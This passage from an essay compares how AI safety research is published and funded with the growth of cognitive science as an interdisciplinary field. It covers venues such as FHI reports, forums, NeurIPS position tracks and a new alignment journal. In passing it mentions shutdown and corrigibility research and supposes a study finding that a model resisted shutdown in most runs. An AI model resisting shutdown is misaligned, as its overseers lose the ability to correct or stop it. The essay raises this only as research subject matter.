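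The study covered only six units, and several of its authors worked at the Sussex unit. The citation averages are imprecise, and after one common adjustment for differences between fields, two of the business schools came out slightly ahead. The top rank may also look narrow partly because it contains so few journals. But the main result doesn't depend on the citations. Business scholars drew up a list that put business journals at the top, and people who wrote for other readers scored badly on it.

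Innovation scholars at least had *Research Policy*, which is about midway between management and economics in the study's citation map. For a long time, AI risk researchers had no journal like it.

### Reports and books

Some researchers published through their own institutes instead. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* lists 26 technical reports from 2008 to 2024, about a third of them on AI. FHI describes some of these papers as "too brief, technical, or far from the mainstream interest" for a journal. The first report is five pages long. Others would have been far too long for a journal, such as Eric Drexler's 2019 report on how AI services might develop, at about 200 pages.

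A report could be the first version of a more conventional publication. The model of an AI race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman appeared in *AI & Society*, a journal with a broad scope, three years after it appeared on FHI's list. Work on the shutdown problem took longer to reach a journal. Armstrong's report "Utility indifference" came out in 2010, "Corrigibility", which he co-wrote, appeared at a workshop in 2015, and Thornley's theorems were published in a philosophy journal in 2024. Readers could use the report in the meantime, but they weren't told whether an expert outside the institute had checked it.

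Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reached many more people. A book has room for philosophy, computer science and strategy in one argument, and its publisher mainly needs enough readers, whatever their discipline. Books also help philosophers' careers, but computer science departments usually give them much less weight than conference papers. A young researcher in either field takes a risk by spending several years on one book before a tenure review.

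### Papers that nobody submitted

Much other work appeared only on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Transformer credits both with quick, detailed discussions that are rare in traditional venues. Authors can become members of the Alignment Forum only after they gain "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong. A job in alignment is not enough. Unlike journal editors, who consider a paper's subject and method, the forum's members consider what else the author has written.

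Much of this work was never submitted to a journal or conference. The reasons researchers gave Krueger (2023, *Publish or perish*) concerned their audience, skills and time, not rejection. But he calls his account a "stylized recounting" of a few conversations, so we can't tell from it how common each reason was.

Krueger added a more cynical explanation, that people who don't publish face less competition because anyone who wants to work on their topic has to talk to them. Readers objected that forum posts are free and easier to read than papers, and that an idea is easier to steal if it appears only on a forum. Krueger replied that he was describing incentives, not accusing anyone of bad motives.

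The readers' more useful disagreement was about whether formal publication was worth the time it took. One, who worked on neuroscience and alignment, thought that getting results into conferences would cut the amount of research some people did by half or more. He reached neuroscientists by reading their papers closely and then talking to them. Another, who wrote for both forums and journals, answered that referees would quickly and harshly criticize much forum work for repeating research its writers had never heard of. Researchers in natural language processing gave this some support when they complained to Transformer that newcomers to interpretability tend to reinvent existing methods.

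Another argument was that people publish too little even when they correctly judge the effort involved. Suppose a proper paper takes its author four weeks, helps the author as much as one extra week of work would, and saves ten strangers a week each. The author loses three weeks by writing it, but the field as a whole gains seven. Krueger suggested that funders should pay only people who produce work that outsiders can assess. A critic replied that thousands of academics already work under that condition.

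Rejected papers are easier to identify in a few cases, such as the functional decision theory paper, which a philosophy journal turned down. The evidence on preprint servers is less clear. Krueger's readers disagreed about whether arXiv, where computer scientists post papers before review, had refused forum posts because of their subject. One reader thought the authors had converted the posts into papers too hastily, and pointed to similar papers that arXiv had accepted. Another had thoroughly rewritten two pieces for arXiv and thought it was worth the effort.

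For the researchers Krueger spoke to, not submitting was probably a bigger cause than rejection, but the two are hard to separate when authors expect a desk rejection. FHI itself judged some of its reports too far from mainstream interests for a journal, and nobody can now tell how often an editor would have agreed.

### Position papers at machine learning conferences

Two machine learning conferences have since opened tracks for position papers, ICML in 2024 and NeurIPS in 2025, according to *NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* (Engelhardt and Rudin, 2025). In its 2026 call, NeurIPS defines a position paper as one that argues for a view about what should be done, while its other papers mostly report what researchers have already achieved. NeurIPS accepts a wider range of methods in this track and judges significance by different criteria.

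NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, could now publish a paper that argues for limits on AI training without reporting an experiment. In its advice to authors, NeurIPS (2026) gives "Deployment of agentic AI is hurting society" as an example of a suitable topic and promises to put more weight on the quality of a paper's argument. NeurIPS (2026) also asked experts from "a diverse range of disciplines" to volunteer as area chairs, who manage the reviewers and recommend decisions. A political scientist who volunteered could therefore oversee the review of a paper on treaties.

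The tracks have strict rules. ICML requires the position to be stated in the abstract and again, in bold, in the introduction, and it sends technical work without a real position to the main track. In 2025, NeurIPS desk-rejected what it called "semi-technical papers", which typically urged everyone to adopt the authors' own method and offered benchmark results as evidence. The candidate's 40-page paper has a better reason to combine technical work with a position, but it would still be safest for her to send the theorem and experiment to the main track and the treaty clause to the position track. Each set of reviewers could then judge its part more competently, but nobody would be responsible for checking whether the theorem supported the clause.

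Position papers were also accepted less often than main-track papers. NeurIPS (2025) received nearly 700 position papers in the first year, fully considered 496, and accepted 40 of those, or about 8%, compared with about 25% in the main track. In 2026 NeurIPS announced that it would desk-reject 178 position papers for breaking its policy on AI-written text. These were 18.4% of the total, which implies about 970 submissions. NeurIPS asked for evidence that people had done a substantial part of the work on another 123.

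### arXiv's limits

AI-written papers also made it harder to circulate arguments before review. In 2025 arXiv stopped considering position papers and literature reviews in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. The news site 404 Media reported that arXiv did this because language models had made it quick and easy to write papers without new results. arXiv described the change mostly as stricter enforcement of its existing rules.

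The rule doesn't affect papers that report a new theorem or experiment. But if NeurIPS rejects a paper that makes an argument, its author can no longer post it in arXiv's computer science section and wait for other researchers to respond. The Stanford Digital Repository invited Stanford's computer scientists to post such papers there instead, philosophers can use PhilPapers, and lawyers and economists can use SSRN. Independent researchers writing for computer scientists have the most to lose, because they have no university repository and computer scientists seldom look at PhilPapers or SSRN.

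### A journal for alignment

In 2026 a group of researchers launched *The Alignment Journal* for work that existing venues had trouble judging. It began by inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its editors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, now a professor at MIT, and Vanessa Kosoy, who works outside universities. Vincent Conitzer and Paul Christiano are among its advisers.

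The editors mainly consider whether a paper's claim would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. Thornley's theorems would easily pass this test, but a finding that one model resisted shutdown in most runs would pass only if it supported a more general claim. The editors also welcome failed proof attempts, if the authors can explain why they failed, and work that connects alignment with decision theory, agent foundations or moral philosophy.

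Referees also have to decide whether a paper is the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now. Researchers who write a paper on program games would therefore no longer have to present it as a contribution to logic or economics.

Open Philanthropy struggled to find suitable referees when it reviewed MIRI's work, and the journal hopes that paying reviewers will help. It plans to pay most of them between $500 and $2,000. Under one draft schedule, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, with that sum doubled for an excellent review. The reviewer would also earn $100 for each week the review arrived early and $300 for writing a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Someone who wrote an excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered it two weeks early and wrote the summary would earn $1,500. The founders had tried smaller payments, about $850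 a paper, for the proceedings of a 2025 conference. They admit that academics may see the scheme as another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money.

The journal is open to more disciplines than a machine learning conference is, but for now it is unlikely to review papers on AI governance, ethics or AI's effects on society. It also desk-rejects position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. The candidate could send it her theorem, perhaps with the experiment as support, but she would again have to publish the treaty clause elsewhere.

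Researchers in safety and ethics can also meet through IASEAI, an association for safe and ethical AI. Roytburg and Miller, who wrote their study of the divide for its members, describe it as explicitly positioned where safety, ethics and alignment overlap. Their count excluded preprints, partly because they had not been peer reviewed. Someone who had published only reports and forum posts would not appear in their data.

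### Whether hiring committees count them

Evidence on how hiring committees treat position papers or the new journal is hard to find. In *We Are Over-Indexing on Paper Acceptance*, the machine learning researcher Colin Raffel suspects that tenure and funding decisions depend heavily on accepted papers, though he says he has less experience with those decisions. A committee that only counted papers might treat a NeurIPS position paper like any other NeurIPS paper, but a committee that read it might ask what the author had discovered.

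Raffel also describes an experiment in which NeurIPS had two separate groups review the same submissions. The groups often disagreed, and he thinks acceptance is close to a coin toss for papers of middling quality. This randomness would be worse for someone who divides her work between fields. If the candidate's two machine learning papers were both of middling quality, there would be a one in four chance that both were rejected in any one round, leaving computer scientists with no papers of hers to count. A specialist with six such papers would have only a one in 64 chance of having them all rejected.

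The alignment journal plans to have the permanent identifiers and serial number that universities look for. But because it is new, it is not on any list of top journals, and a paper in it might count for nothing at first at a school that relies on such a list. Its editors could help a tenure candidate sooner, because several hold university posts and could write one of the outside letters that a tenure review requires.

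## Cognitive science, an interdisciplinary field built by a foundation

Cognitive science, the study of how minds work, draws on psychology, linguistics, computer science, philosophy, anthropology and neuroscience. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a large American charity, paid to develop it in universities. Cognitive scientists have had their own journal since 1977, while alignment researchers got theirs in 2026. Cognitive science now also has a society, an annual conference, many degree programmes and some departments, so it is probably the closest precedent for donors who want to establish AI safety as an academic subject. But cognitive scientists disagree about whether their field succeeded, partly because psychologists have come to dominate it.

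### Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies

In 1945 the psychologist Jerome Bruner sought an appointment in Harvard's Department of Sociology. Leading psychologists supported him, as did some people with a vote in sociology, including Talcott Parsons. According to *Instituting the science of mind* (Cohen-Cole, 2007), two other sociologists, Pitirim Sorokin and Carle Zimmerman, blocked the appointment because they thought Bruner's interests and methods were too far from their own field. Universities seldom make such reasons public, but these are known because Harvard kept the letters.

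Bruner and another Harvard psychologist, George Miller, opened the Center for Cognitive Studies in 1960. Miller recalled that the Second World War had forced both of them to work with other disciplines and had given them "intellectual claustrophobia". People who spent time at the Center included the linguist Noam Chomsky, the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, the paediatrician T. Berry Brazelton and Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making and organisations and helped start AI research.

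At first the Center's researchers borrowed one another's methods. Miller and Chomsky, for example, wrote together on mathematical models of how people use language. Several years later, Cohen-Cole finds, the researchers mostly worked in parallel. He calls the early culture interdisciplinary and the later one multidisciplinary. Researchers probably have most reason to look at other fields' methods before they have found one that works for them.

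The Center closed in 1972, after twelve years, but its people continued the work elsewhere. Donald Norman, one of its psychologists, later helped start the field's journal, society and first department.

### A theory that several fields could use

For much of the early twentieth century, most American psychologists were behaviourists, who explained behaviour by stimuli and rewards and distrusted theories about what went on in the mind. Abrahamsen and Bechtel, in *History and core themes*, describe how this changed. Miller dated the birth of cognitive science to 11 September 1956, during a symposium at MIT that included three influential papers:

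- Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in immediate memory, but that they get around the limit by grouping. Few people can remember 149217761860 as twelve digits, but it is easy as three dates, 1492, 1776 and 1860.
- Chomsky treated grammar as a set of rules that generate sentences. One rule might replace "sentence" with "noun phrase + verb phrase", and another might replace "verb phrase" with "verb + noun phrase".
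- Allen Newell and Simon presented a computer program that found proofs in logic.

Chomsky's rules and the logic program both manipulate symbols based only on their form. For example, a program can derive "q or p" from any statement p, whatever p and q mean. Psychologists soon began to describe thinking in the same way. They could then write a theory of problem solving as a program and check whether it behaved as people do, while AI researchers could use the same program to solve problems.

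By 1975, when the field had its name, researchers in psychology, linguistics and AI had shared a theory for years. Studying what happens inside the mind had also become respectable again.

### The 1978 report and foundation money

Sloan was among the 25 largest American foundations. Around 1989 it had more than $550 million in assets and gave away $20 million a year, nearly 90% of it for science fellowships and programmes, according to The Scientist's *Funding Briefs*.

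In 1978, Miller and two colleagues wrote a report on cognitive science for the foundation's advisers. *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic* (Gentner, 2019) reproduces the report's best-known diagram, which shows the links among psychology, linguistics, AI, philosophy, anthropology and neuroscience and marks them as strong or weak. In practice, psychology, linguistics and AI were the core, and the other three disciplines had smaller roles.

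The report said that a common research objective had created the field: "to discover the representational and computational capacities of the mind" and how the brain realises them. People still disagree about how much unity this objective promised. It leaves researchers free to choose their methods, but it assumes that minds represent things and compute, which a strict behaviourist would have rejected.

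When the report came out, the field already had a theory, a name and a journal, so Sloan was helping a group that had begun to organise itself. We can't tell how far the group would have got without the money.

Foundations also supported interdisciplinary work through a later programme in cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought. Dupont reported in *New Funding for Cognitive Neuroscience* that the McDonnell Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts set aside $12 million for the programme's first three years. They especially wanted to support postdoctoral work unlikely to get money elsewhere. Researchers could apply for $30,000 a year for two years, and the foundations preferred projects that needed at least two of the field's specialties. Interdisciplinary projects therefore had an advantage with these foundations that they would rarely have in a tenure vote.

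More than a dozen universities also competed for six institutional grants of $1.2 million each, according to The Scientist's *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience*. The grants totalled $7.2 million, 60% of the initial budget. The University of California San Diego shared one with two neighbouring institutes, Scripps and Salk. Los Angeles Times' *La Jolla Institutions to Create Brain Research Center* describes their plan for a joint centre where students from each institution could work with senior researchers. Three-year grants are too short to pay for permanent professorships, so universities that wanted to continue the work had to find posts for it themselves.

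### A journal, a society and a few departments

The founders of the journal *Cognitive Science* were two AI researchers, Roger Schank and Eugene Charniak, and two psychologists with a strong interest in AI, Allan Collins and Norman. Three of them incorporated the Cognitive Science Society in 1979, which took over the journal the following year. By the early 1990s, the Society's annual meeting had about 500 participants and 140 papers and posters.

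The journal published only three to five articles an issue, so authors had room to explain their methods to readers from other fields. The editors also tried to signal that more disciplines were welcome. Schunn and colleagues report that the original subtitle named artificial intelligence, psychology and language. In 1988 the journal listed five disciplines in alphabetical order, and in 1997 it added anthropology and education. But Schunn and colleagues found no first author from an anthropology department in the years they sampled, up to 2002.

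San Diego went furthest towards making the field a discipline. The Society held its founding meeting there in 1979, and in 1986 the university decided to create a Department of Cognitive Science, which UCSD's *Department History* calls the first in the world. The university also kept an interdisciplinary doctorate, in which twelve departments take part, including music and psychiatry. Students can choose between that degree and the department's own doctorate. The new department could therefore hire and promote cognitive scientists without cutting them off from other departments.

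Most universities that taught cognitive science did so through a programme, which was cheaper than a department. When Stillings reported on undergraduate teaching in the early 1990s, more than 40 universities and colleges had programmes in the field, but only a few had departments. The rest relied on teachers who held posts in other departments. Johns Hopkins, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Central European University had cognitive science departments by 2019, but an up-to-date count is hard to find.

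Researchers could also find jobs without a new department. In the mid-1990s, Schunn and colleagues compared the training of authors at the Society's meetings with the departments that employed them, leaving out people in companies, government laboratories and cognitive science departments. About a fifth of the rest worked outside the discipline they had trained in. Of these, 31% were computer scientists in psychology departments and 23% were psychologists in computer science departments. Together these two groups made up about 11% of the authors compared, so psychology and computer science departments were willing to hire at least some people trained in the other field.

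Almost no authors said they had trained in cognitive science itself. San Diego had decided to create its department less than ten years earlier, so few people could have earned a doctorate in the field by then. The new departments had to hire their first faculty from older disciplines, mostly psychology.

### What happened to cognitive science

In 2019 Rafael Núñez and five co-authors published "What happened to cognitive science?" in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour*. They wanted to know whether the original mixture of disciplines had become a coherent field. Bender (2019), in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, lists their four indicators:

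- Authors: the affiliations given in 1,020 articles published in *Cognitive Science* since 2000.
- Citations: the journals that *Cognitive Science* cited, and those that cited it, in 2000, 2007 and 2014.
- Staff: the subjects in which current cognitive science faculty had taken their doctorates.
- Teaching: the courses that cognitive science programmes required.

Psychology was heavily over-represented among the journal's authors and citations. Staff and courses varied so much between universities that Núñez and his co-authors found no shared core. Anthropology, one of the six disciplines in the 1978 diagram, had almost vanished. Doctoral programmes employed nobody trained in anthropology and required no course in it. The researchers concluded that the field had "failed to transition to a mature inter-disciplinary coherent field".

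Other counts confirm the imbalance. According to Schunn and colleagues, 41% of the journal's first authors worked in computer science during its first five years. By 2002, 64% worked in psychology. Gentner also cites figures from Richard Cooper on the fields that authors named when they submitted papers. The shares add up to more than 100%, so authors could evidently name more than one field.

| Field named by authors | 2002–2006 | 2015–2019 |
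|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 78.0% | 70.7% |
| Linguistics | 21.3% | 25.2% |
| AI and computer science | 25.3% | 11.6% |

Psychology's share was no longer growing, but AI's had fallen by more than half. Computer scientists seem to have left for their own reasons. Schunn and colleagues think many left when AI researchers formed their own association in the early 1980s, and Gentner adds that many now work in companies on projects that don't require thinking about cognition.

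Psychologists may have made it harder for researchers from other disciplines to stay. Gentner asks the journal's reviewers to stop insisting that every paper include an experiment on people. Applying psychology's standard in this way would exclude good computer simulations and most philosophy from a journal founded to combine several disciplines. In the years Schunn and colleagues sampled, up to the mid-1990s, about 12% of the works cited in the journal were in linguistics, but only about 2% of its first authors came from linguistics departments.

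### The defence of many methods

Gentner accepts that psychology has too much influence, but denies that the founders wanted a single theory. She asked two of them, Norman and Collins. Norman answered that he "most definitely did NOT believe" there would ever be one coherent view of cognition, and that no discipline has one. Collins said they had simply thought that AI, psychology and computational linguistics were working on related issues and that a journal would be useful. Both men were recalling events from forty years earlier and had just read an article calling their field a failure, but their accounts fit the 1978 report, which named an objective and six disciplines.

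Gentner's best example is connectionism. In the 1980s some researchers replaced rules and symbols with networks of simple units that learn by changing the strength of their connections. This was an earlier form of the method behind today's leading AI models. Supporters of the older theory attacked the work fiercely, but the journal and the conference accepted it. If cognitive scientists had settled on one theory in 1978, they would probably have chosen symbols and missed connectionism.

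She compares the field to speakers of six languages who meet to solve a common problem. Each can learn one or two of the other languages, but they won't invent a seventh. The best exchanges are likely to involve two or three fields at a time. The journal's record is consistent with this. In 1996 and 1997, 17% of its articles combined methods, and all but one of these paired psychological experiments with computer simulations.

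The demand for coherence may also be too strict. Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, points out that psychologists still disagree about the main cause of forgetting, one of the first things they studied. Sigmund Koch wanted to rename psychology "the psychological studies" because he thought it could never be coherent. Yet LibreTexts' *Cognitive Science or the Cognitive Sciences?* notes that hundreds of universities have psychology departments, so a subject can have departments almost everywhere without a shared theory.

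Schunn thinks the differences between departments may be sensible. Nobody can master six disciplines, so Johns Hopkins emphasises linguistics, Central European University emphasises neuroscience and Rensselaer emphasises psychology. Students can choose between them, and a cut in neuroscience funding wouldn't damage every department. This is a good argument where students and researchers are concerned, but the differences also mean that employers can infer less about what someone knows from a doctorate in cognitive science.

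He also objects to how Núñez and his co-authors analysed the citations. They used hierarchical clustering, which builds a tree by joining the most similar journals first and then repeatedly joining the resulting groups. If 40% of a journal's citations are to psychology, 30% to linguistics and 30% to AI, the tree has to put the journal on one branch, probably psychology, which hides most of its links to the other two fields. Schunn notes that the tree still showed the main cognitive science journals moving closer together and further from traditional cognitive psychology. His criticism affects only one of the four indicators, and he doesn't dispute psychology's dominance.

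Bender, who wants anthropologists to return, looked at the Society's other journal, *Topics in Cognitive Science*. Between 2009 and 2018 it published 42 collections of papers on particular topics, and 13 of them included anthropological work. About 12% of the individual contributions dealt with anthropology or culture, or used anthropological methods. She explains that the usual counts miss some of this work because anthropologists often publish books, and those who study cognition often work in other departments. One article in *Cognitive Science* drew more than half of its 51 references from anthropology, but only two of those were to anthropology journals.

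The two journals differ partly because *Topics in Cognitive Science* asks its editors to seek out neglected work and a range of perspectives, while *Cognitive Science* mostly chooses from submissions. Psychology also has ten to a hundred times as many potential authors as anthropology, so a journal that treats every submission equally will still publish mostly psychology. Editors can correct for this, but they have to keep doing so for as long as the disciplines differ in size.

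Other replies reject the verdict more completely. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.’s (2019) ‘What happened to cognitive science?’*, say the field is thriving in both research and education. Goldstone (2019), in *Becoming cognitive science*, thinks it has one coherent subject, the nature of minds, and gives a central place to agents with goals, including their own persistence. That is surprisingly close to the shutdown problem. A cognitive science department could therefore plausibly house some work on agent foundations, though its psychologists would probably ask for evidence about minds that already exist.

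The defenders are right that a field can do well without a single theory. Their case is weaker on the balance between disciplines, as Gentner, Bender and Schunn all concede. The field's institutions survived, but it fell well short of the balance shown in the 1978 diagram.

### Building AI safety the same way

By bradleclerc's rough estimate, outside funding for AI safety in 2024 was more than twice Sloan's entire annual grant budget around 1989, which would be worth roughly $50 million today. AI safety's donors also funded universities. Open Philanthropy's grants to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI averaged about $1.75 million a year, compared with about $1 million in today's money for each of the six cognitive neuroscience grants.

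The cognitive neuroscience programme held a competition and supported several universities at once, whereas AI safety's donors put large sums into a few centres and gave much of the rest to non-profits. If Abbott is right that departments depend on one another to hire their graduates, six modest programmes may do more to establish a subject than one rich institute. Fairness research also benefited from smaller grants to many institutions. But AI safety's early donors may have had less choice, because few universities had anyone who wanted the money for this purpose.

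People in AI safety have also had less theory in common. In 1965, a linguist and an AI researcher could both talk about rules and symbols. An engineer and a lawyer may both worry about losing control of AI, but neither can use that concern to check the other's work. Agent foundations might have supplied a common theory, but most alignment researchers now experiment on trained models without one. Cognitive science kept its journal and society after connectionists challenged its original theory, so a shared theory may be more useful for starting a field than for keeping it going.

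Students of cognitive science could look for academic jobs in psychology or computer science if no cognitive science department was hiring. Similarly, people who work on alignment experiments can apply to computer science departments, and students of AI governance can apply to law or politics departments. People in agent foundations would find this much harder. AI safety graduates also have many openings in companies and non-profits. These jobs make the subject a safer choice, but they draw away people who might otherwise have pressed universities to create posts.

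Computer science could dominate AI safety the way psychology came to dominate cognitive science. It already supplies most of the faculty at Berkeley's centre. But lawyers and political scientists have their own journals and departments, which should protect governance research.

Such dominance would also have benefits. Gentner thinks cognitive science made psychology far more interesting because it let psychologists propose theories of mental structure and build detailed computer models. If computer scientists take over alignment, they may likewise treat loss of control as an ordinary technical problem. But they could neglect work they find hard to judge, just as the journal seldom published anthropology despite naming it in its subtitle.

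The comparison is weakest on stigma. American psychologists had stopped treating the mind as a disreputable subject well before Sloan's committee reported, so the foundation was backing ideas that leading universities already took seriously. Open Philanthropy and other donors, by contrast, paid for AI safety while many computer scientists still thought it eccentric. A programme like Sloan's might have failed for AI safety in 2005, and might do much better now.

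Time also matters more to AI safety than it did to cognitive science. Cognitive science took 21 years to get from the MIT symposium to a journal, and another nine to get a department. AI safety took 26 years to get from the opening of what became MIRI to the launch of the alignment journal, which is not much slower. But nobody in 1956 thought a theory of memory had to be ready by a certain date, whereas many people in AI safety expect very capable systems within a few years.

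AI risk research also needs more agreement among its disciplines than cognitive science does. Cognitive scientists can reasonably leave several theories of the mind in competition for decades. But a company deciding whether to release an AI model, or a government deciding whether to allow the release, needs one answer. An engineer, an economist and a lawyer may all have to agree on it.
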